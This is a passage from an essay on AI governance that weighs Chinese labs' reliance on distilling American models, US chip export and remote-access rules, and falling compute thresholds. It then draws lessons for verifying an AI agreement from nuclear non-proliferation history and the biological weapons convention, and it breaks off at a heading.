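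The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five. With that ratio, the same formula would put China only about eight months behind, leaving almost nothing to attribute to distillation. IFP's ratio is more relevant because it compares the labs that train the models, while the Federal Reserve compared whole countries. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has put the American labs' compute advantage at between ten and a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Still, the estimate is uncertain enough that distillation could be worth much less than 6.5 months, or somewhat more.

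American developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which is expensive partly because it involves many failed attempts. Distillation lets a follower copy the successful solutions without repeating those attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation can substantially improve a small model, but it is weaker evidence that the method can produce a frontier model.

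Researchers disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without it, a view in line with IFP's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It examines Anthropic's account of what three Chinese labs used its models for and concludes that the effect was very mixed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

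### What a slowdown would do to the followers

ChinaTalk concludes from these estimates that if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would probably slow down too, at least partly, because they gain so much from following. Chinese labs can distill American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training data and practice environments a few months later for a fraction of the original price.

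If a rule made American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer for a model to copy. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or widen, since the American labs could keep improving their models in the meantime. A limit on compute or on the use of AI in AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. By the formula above, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of a 13-month lead.

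The argument has weak points, several of which ChinaTalk raises. Nobody has directly measured how much Chinese labs gain in total from following American ones, and estimates of the gain from distillation alone vary widely. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences last, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but their progress will depend less on American labs, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

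Learning from a leading developer's model is hardest to prevent in programming. The developer can hide the model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a Chinese lab can run the code to check that it works. Further progress in programming would also be the most worrying, because a model that programs well can attack computer systems or help to build its successor. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese labs, about 13 million of them from a MiniMax campaign that focused on programming.

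A complete American pause is a harder test than a slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in six months, assuming that the time it would need equals its present lag. But scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these are different quantities. The lag is usually measured as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. How long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level is a forecast that depends on the follower's future chips and talent.

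Chinese labs might still catch up in about six months during an American pause, because they could go on distilling the American models that already exist. Passing those models would take longer, with nothing newer to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, apparently had this in mind when he banned his own AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said copying could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let the company overtake. Chinese labs might therefore take more than six months to reach dangerous capabilities if those lie well beyond today's frontier. They would take six months or less if today's best models are already dangerous.

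Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States and China halted together, someone else would take a couple of years to catch up. This assumes that nobody enforces the halt elsewhere. The two countries would make or control most of the chips that a third would need, so they could lengthen that period a good deal just by refusing to sell those chips.

A longer lead might not make American politicians more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If "far enough" always means further than now, no evidence about the size of the lead can refute premise 5.

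### Keeping chips from a defector

The United States has tried since 2022 to deny China advanced AI chips, so its export controls are the best evidence of how well a coalition could keep them from a defector. The controls have raised China's costs without cutting off its supply. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Yet 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

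Some of those chips are legal. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, in January 2026, but the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chipmakers. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that gamers and designers normally use, which fall just under the US limits.

Some chips are smuggled. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, some of them relabelled with an invented brand. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which would need nearly eight months at full use to reach 10^26 operations. A single smuggling ring can therefore supply enough chips to reach that total, though far fewer than a leading developer has. Better enforcement helps limit smuggling. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the United States threatened to restrict shipments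 there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

The largest channel is renting servers. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the engineers had perhaps 2,400 chips. At full use, these could perform 10^25 operations in about seven weeks, but 10^26 would take about 16 months.

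The US Commerce Department released a rule against such arrangements on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is and whoever owns it, if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full use, 750 H100s would take about five months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than four years to reach California's 10^26.

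The rule addresses some obvious evasions. It counts linked data centres together, covers customers who rent on behalf of a Chinese company, and can apply to chips that a foreign data centre already has. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Suppliers also need a licence for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where smuggling is a particular risk.

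The rule's effect will depend on the licences, which officials decide case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, which gives a company like ByteDance a lawful reason to rent chips that might also be able to train models.

On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly delayed its next releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and suggested that Chinese models' lag might grow to nine months. The new rule had been in force for little more than a week and gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so any effect by then came from earlier restrictions or from landlords acting early.

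Washington could also act through the companies that run data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of investment. The paper cites an estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run about half of the rest, the US government has some legal authority over roughly three-quarters of the total. Unlike an ordinary export ban, that authority extends to chips that have already left the country.

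These shares are rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for compute, counted planned projects as well as finished ones, and stopped collecting data in 2024. They could not identify the operator of projects worth 36% of the total, and Chinese data centres probably appear less often in public sources. Legal authority is also weaker than control, because a host government has its own claim over a data centre on its territory. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that the host government could compel the company to disclose data or change how it operates.

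Denying a country chips also gives it a reason to make its own. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and Beijing was willing to turn down Nvidia's H200 to help China's chip industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reported in 2025 that China expected to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Once it does, other suppliers will lose most of their power to hold it back.

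### How the compute requirement falls

Even if nobody acquired more chips, more actors would be able to build a given model every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train it with less compute. Epoch AI describes this progress in terms of "effective compute", which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient, a developer can do what once took three times as many chips.

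If a result takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the same result will take C / g^t operations after t years. The table starts from 10^26 operations and uses two plausible values of g.

| Years from now | Efficiency improves 3x a year | Efficiency improves 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
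| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^22 |

After four years at the slower rate, a hundred of today's chips running at full capacity could produce the result in about five months. After four years at the faster rate, a single server with eight chips could do it in less than four months. No export control could keep eight chips from a determined state, and probably none could keep them from a rich criminal group.

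A fixed threshold therefore becomes weaker every year. Within a year or two, a new model as capable as those California's law was written for would fall below the state's threshold. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for runs above 10^22. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would fall below their ban after a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one. Their draft allows the parties to lower both thresholds, but each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under supervision.

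Epoch calls the simple calculation oversimplified because it assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. If some methods save a lot of compute only in very large runs, a small defector will gain less from them than the table suggests. A defector could also gain more than the table suggests, because it can distil a finished model as well as use better methods.

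The rate of improvement also depends on the rules. Developers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and according to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch's Anson Ho, there is little reason to think that labs with few chips find them faster. Halting frontier training would therefore probably slow improvement. Scher and colleagues want to slow it further by banning research that leads towards superintelligence. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a researcher can think of a better method alone and quickly explain it to a colleague.

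### Whether denial only buys time

Denying chips to a defector can only delay it from reaching a given level of capability. The delay might be long for a small state and short for China, but better methods and new chip factories will eventually end it unless progress in both stops.

If everyone else keeps advancing, a defector's model will be outdated by the time it is built. Someone who builds today's best model in 2030 will face defenders with four more years of progress. This could make a great difference to cyberattacks, because defenders can fix the flaws first, and to a military lead, which depends on what rivals have. In these cases, a lasting lag protects those who comply even though the defector's models keep improving.

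It protects them much less from a pandemic. A model that can guide someone through making a dangerous germ is just as useful to that person even if a better model exists elsewhere. The better model helps only if someone has already used it to strengthen defences such as vaccines and DNA screening.

Letting the frontier advance also makes it easier for defectors to follow. Every new model gives them something better to distil, and part of the money spent on it goes into methods that later reduce the cost of training. An agreement that stopped the frontier would remove most of this help, but defenders would also stop getting better models. Such an agreement makes more sense for dangers that better models cannot defend against, above all an uncontrolled superintelligence. To work, it would have to include China and keep lowering its thresholds as methods improved. If methods improve 6x a year,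 training that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^22 after a little over five years, and an eight-chip server can perform that many in about two weeks. An agreement that still relied on counting chips would then have to track individual servers.

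## What nuclear non-proliferation shows about defectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the nearest precedent for an AI agreement that a few determined states might break. Inspectors have been counting uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and dangerous inputs, for more than fifty years. Several states broke the treaty, three nuclear powers never joined, and one member left and built a bomb.

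The treaty has two classes of member. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested a bomb before 1967. They may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check. In return, it keeps the right to nuclear energy, and members with the technology promise to share it. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

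The fear that states that comply will fall behind dates from the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers reportedly eased this worry by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. They gave up little by doing so, since their weapons stayed off limits to inspectors.

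### How inspectors count bomb material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, runs the inspections. Under the basic agreement that the treaty requires, a state reports every facility that holds nuclear material and keeps accounts for each. Inspectors then check whether the books balance:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

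Inspectors count and weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and put cameras and tamper-evident seals on stored material so they don't have to measure it again. The measured amount seldom matches the records exactly, because powder sticks to pipes and instruments have errors. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the accounts alone cannot rule out a loss of 80 kg.

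The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so 80 kg is enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that bomb-makers need. Baker cites critics who think a bomb could take only an eighth to a half of these amounts.

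Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they sample. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state wants to steal 8 kg. If it empties four cans, inspectors who check 44 at random have a 91% chance of opening at least one empty can. That is about the standard the IAEA sets for the most sensitive material. If the state takes 80 grams from every can instead, inspectors can expose the theft by accurately measuring any one container. Inspectors therefore measure many containers roughly and a few very carefully.

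Inspectors also have to find a theft soon enough for somebody to react. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA has a target detection time, called the timeliness goal, for each kind of material and uses it to decide how often to inspect. The IAEA compares this goal with the conversion time, the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

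| Material | Conversion time | Usual interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 12 months |

For metal, the interval between scheduled checks is at least three times as long as the conversion time, so a state that had everything else ready could finish the parts before the next check. It would still have to assemble the weapon, and a camera or a surprise visit might catch it first. Even the best-known verification system therefore does not quite guarantee timely detection by its own standard.

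### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had been a treaty member for over a decade when Israel bombed its main research reactor in 1981. Iraq then started a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings next to those that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors correctly found the declared material in order. They learned of the secret programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991, about ten years after the programme began. UN inspectors then dismantled it.

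The basic agreement was never meant to find secret plants. According to Baker, its negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would do that, and that few states could master the whole process alone. They also thought governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere. But the intelligence agencies missed most of what Iraq was doing.

Baker writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these agreements. Iraq came close. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to recover highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, but the war cut this short. Still, cheats generally avoided inspected sites and built elsewhere.

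In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must also report places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and some research laboratories. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice, and they can take swabs almost anywhere in the country to look for particles of uranium or plutonium. A state must have a protocol before the IAEA will conclude that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use.

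The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to swab, and resolving a suspicion can take years. For 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Almost no state is known to have had a weapons programme while applying the protocol, but the protocol is optional, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign it.

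### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months they found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. It refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, announced in 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, and then suspended its withdrawal. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium as well. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

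Inspectors detected North Korea's non-compliance fourteen years before its nuclear test, but the response failed to stop the programme. An attack would have risked a war that devastated Seoul, which North Korean artillery can reach, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The warning did lead to some delay, because the freeze kept the plutonium reactor shut for eight years.

Baker notes that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is true, but it makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was, because North Korea ran its reactor and separated plutonium as a member, then used the treaty's withdrawal provision.

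### Libya and the Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries.

Libya joined the treaty in 1975 and began buying from Khan in the late 1990s. It received centrifuges, thousands of parts and drawings of a bomb. IAEA inspectors noticed none of this, but British and American intelligence had infiltrated the network. In October 2003 they arranged to stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was already negotiating secretly with both governments and gave up the programme that December. Libya shipped the equipment out and the United States lifted most of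 its sanctions. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

After six years of buying, Libya had the drawings but only a few working centrifuges and no bomb material. Even with copied designs, getting the machines to run was slow work. The aftermath hurt the prospects for later bargains of this kind. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Gaddafi, and North Korea has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons.

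### Iran

Iran, a treaty member from the start, bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network in the late 1980s. It hid its enrichment work for about fifteen years, until an exiled opposition group publicised the plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. In 2009 Western governments exposed another plant, under a mountain at Fordow.

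In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to apply the Additional Protocol. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later and eventually enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors working under the protocol found man-made uranium particles in swabs from three undeclared sites. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

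On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its basic agreement as well, according to the text of a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that nobody has inspected the plant since and that its exact location is unconfirmed.

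Before the attacks, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A second, longer war began in February 2026. By mid-November, inspectors had made only one visit since the first war, to the Bushehr power station, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). They cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material about once a month but had not done so for seventeen months.

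None of this proves that Iran is making a bomb. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had not moved, though an impression is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

The other members have found it hard to respond together. When the IAEA board ordered Iran in June 2026 to account for its uranium, 21 states voted in favour, ten abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Russia and China can veto any action the council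 proposes.

In a note published by the Mehr News Agency, Iran's mission in Vienna argues that Iran had fully met its obligations and that the inspection agreement contains no rules for wartime. Grossi replies that no circumstances allow a state to suspend the agreement. Iran was still in the treaty in late November, but TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes a senior lawmaker as saying that parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal bill once the leadership decided.

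Iran also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times points out that attacks followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. Whether or not the findings caused the attacks, a government that expects an inspection report to precede a bombing has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Governments would have the same reason to keep inspectors out of data centres if states came to regard strikes as a normal response to a forbidden AI project.

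### India, Israel and Pakistan

Israel, India and Pakistan built their bombs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders believe Israel had its first weapons by the late 1960s, though it has never confirmed this. India tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971 and tested in 1998, a few weeks after India's second series of tests. All three let the IAEA inspect only particular facilities or items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

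After India's nuclear test in 1974, countries that export nuclear technology formed a group to restrict such sales, but the group exempted India in 2008. The sanctions imposed on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests mostly ended within a few years.

The treaty survived all this, and most of these countries' neighbours stayed in it without a bomb. But the countries that stayed outside added three arsenals and also affected what other countries did. Pakistan armed itself largely because of India, and Khan could then sell what Pakistan had learned to treaty members who wanted to cheat. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if a non-party published the weights of a model that the members had agreed not to build.

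### How many tried and how many succeeded

Baker draws on a dataset by the political scientist Philipp Bleek, which dates each state's known pursuit of nuclear weapons. Seven states pursued them while members of the treaty, which forbade it: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Of these, only North Korea obtained them, after leaving the treaty. Ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, three that never joined, North Korea, and South Africa, which dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. Others, including Sweden and Switzerland, explored acquiring them for years and then stopped.

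The treaty's defenders and sceptics disagree about how much of this it caused. Defenders point out that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Sceptics answer that most states that promised not to build a bomb had little wish for one. American protection gave Japan and West Germany a reason not to build their own. In the 1970s, American pressure did more than inspections to make South Korea give up a French plant that could have separated plutonium.

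The seven cases partly support the sceptics. War ended Iraq's programme, an Israeli air raid destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Libya gave up its programme after intelligence work and bargaining. But the treaty forced violators to work in secret, which slowed them down. Iraq relied partly on an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War, because it could build much of the equipment at home without attracting attention. The treaty also let other countries call a secret programme a breach of law when they sought support for sanctions. The numbers alone cannot show how much the treaty helped, because nearly every state has joined and few remain outside it for comparison.

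### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests show how governments decide how much risk of cheating to accept. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some events had to be inspected on site. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared from the inspectors.

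If there were twenty ambiguous tremors in a year, four of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three visits would include at least one test 51% of the time, and seven would do so 85% of the time. Seismologists can improve those odds by reducing the number of ambiguous tremors, but their data cannot establish whether a 51% chance of exposure is good enough.

The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground tests. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere afterwards, China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having, because the states that signed had produced most of the fallout, and the harm from fallout depends on the total amount.

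A 1996 treaty would ban underground tests too, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not. Its network of about 300 sensor stations already operates, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests, according to Baker.

Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. He argues that the problems of verification make one another worse. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets, while limiting access leaves doubts that domestic opponents use to demand more. Better AI tools for analysing the inspectors' data help them catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from it. He adds that a state which expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to accept monitoring.

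### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapon that states can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology whose inputs states compete over. This is right about AI as a whole, but a rule on frontier training would count one of those inputs, just as nuclear safeguards count an input rather than bombs.

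Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on scarce inputs. Obtaining the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, as Baker explains, and obtaining enough advanced chips is among the hardest in building a frontier model. Fewer companies can make those chips than can mine or enrich uranium. But a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as training methods improve. Critics of the significant quantity say that it is up to eight times too high. At rates of improvement that seem plausible, the compute needed falls by a factor of eight in one to two years.

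Chips are also reusable. An inspector can notice that plutonium used in a bomb is missing from the store, but chips used to train a forbidden model are still in their racks afterwards. A chip inventory can show that a defector has not moved its hardware, but verifying compliance also requires finding out what the hardware computed.

Copying matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Libya was still years from a bomb after it got copied drawings, and someone who stole a warhead would have had only one. A stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it, and the thief can make any number of copies. In the IAEA's terms, its conversion time is close to zero, so no schedule of inspections could be frequent enough. An AI agreement therefore has to protect finished models from theft and catch forbidden ones during training.

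The NPT could offer civilian nuclear power as compensation because reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, bombs need far more, and inspectors can measure the difference. No comparable measurement separates a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons, and one model may do both. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes treaties that restrict access to a technology, like the NPT, from those that ban a weapon and leave the technology free, like the ban on anti-personnel mines. CNAS (2022), a Washington defence think tank, favours something closer to the second approach for military AI, since it considers a complete ban infeasible but thinks states could prohibit particular uses. Prohibiting only particular uses preserves civilian benefits but does not address a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it.

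Another difference is that private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments ran nearly all the early nuclear weapons programmes. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes AI laboratories as powerful actors that can change global security faster than states can write rules. But the IAEA has long inspected privately owned reactors through the governments that license them.

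Koonin is right that nuclear work is easier to see than AI training. Uranium particles can stay in a building for years, even after cleaning, while a training run leaves no such residue. Nuclear states also tend to reveal themselves, since a bomb deters only those who know about it. A company or government with a secret AI system might gain more by using it quietly, so a lack of known cheats would be less reassuring.

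Whether one more possessor ruins the agreement depends on the kind of harm it could cause. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but the other members are still better off with nine nuclear powers than with thirty, because deterrence works against a new nuclear power much as it did against the old ones. Deterrence does not work against an AI system that nobody can control, so matching the nuclear record, in which one of seven attempts to get the bomb succeeded, would be a terrible result.

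### Which inspection tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She judges each counterpart by how technically difficult it is, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
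| Database of public information on nuclear activities | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the law requires | Developers publish compute use, incidents and test results | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

The easiest tool is also the least effective against a determined cheat, who will publish nothing. The itemised list, which nuclear accounting relies on, ranks lowest, but for a political reason. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but that no authority has the power to demand the lists. She also stresses that the IAEA compares states' declarations with inspectors' measurements and public sources, so a cheat has to falsify all three consistently.

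Baker, who did much of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously hopeful about rules on training that takes thousands of specialised chips. The main objections to inspecting data centres would be secrecy, cost and lack of precedent, and states overcame all three in the nuclear case. Washington and Moscow told each other where their missiles were based. They put soft covers over warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, less than a frontier model can cost.

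His optimism has two conditions. Engineers must first develop ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's secrets, and at an acceptable price. States should also set up a modest inspection system early, whose powers they can extend later. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors and extended its inspections to secret plants only after it had missed Iraq's. It quickly made the improvements that its existing powers allowed, but those that each country's parliament had to ratify took years, and some states still have not accepted them.

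That gradual approach worked because the coalition found Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, which gave the IAEA time to change its methods. An AI agreement could be strengthened in the same way only if its first serious violation were also caught before it did serious harm, which is one reason to write broad inspection powers into the original text.

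## What biological and chemical weapons bans show about defectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when states promise restraint without inspectors to check on them. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They may still study the same germs for medicine or defence. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

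The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Since 1987 they have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories, but many send none, and nobody checks the reports that are sent. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the convention essentially a gentleman's agreement.

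The negotiators accepted weak verification partly because they thought germs made poor weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, since the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A treaty can do without much verification when states gain almost nothing by cheating, but only if every government agrees that there is so little to gain.

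### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme at about the time the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, even though it was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official text. It had recently founded Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a maker of civilian medicines. By the 1980s, Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories employed tens of thousands of people.

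In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The next year the United States said publicly that it suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Outsiders heard of the outbreak within a year, but it took them more than a decade and a change of regime to establish the cause.

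Two insiders revealed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before any foreigner had seen the Russian military laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

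The first three premises of the argument about defectors were true of the Soviet Union. It broke the rules, it had the means, and nobody stopped it for about seventeen years. The fourth was false, because its programme neither caused the mass deaths that the convention exists to prevent nor gave it a lasting lead. The main countries it might have attacked lost little by complying, since they had nuclear weapons or allies that did. Some of this was luck, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but Biopreparat also worked on diseases that do.

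Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. If his superiors believed the same, the two countries were in something like an assurance game, and inspections could have helped by showing that the United States was complying. But if Soviet leaders wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, only the risk of being caught could have deterred them.

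### Why the convention still has no inspectors

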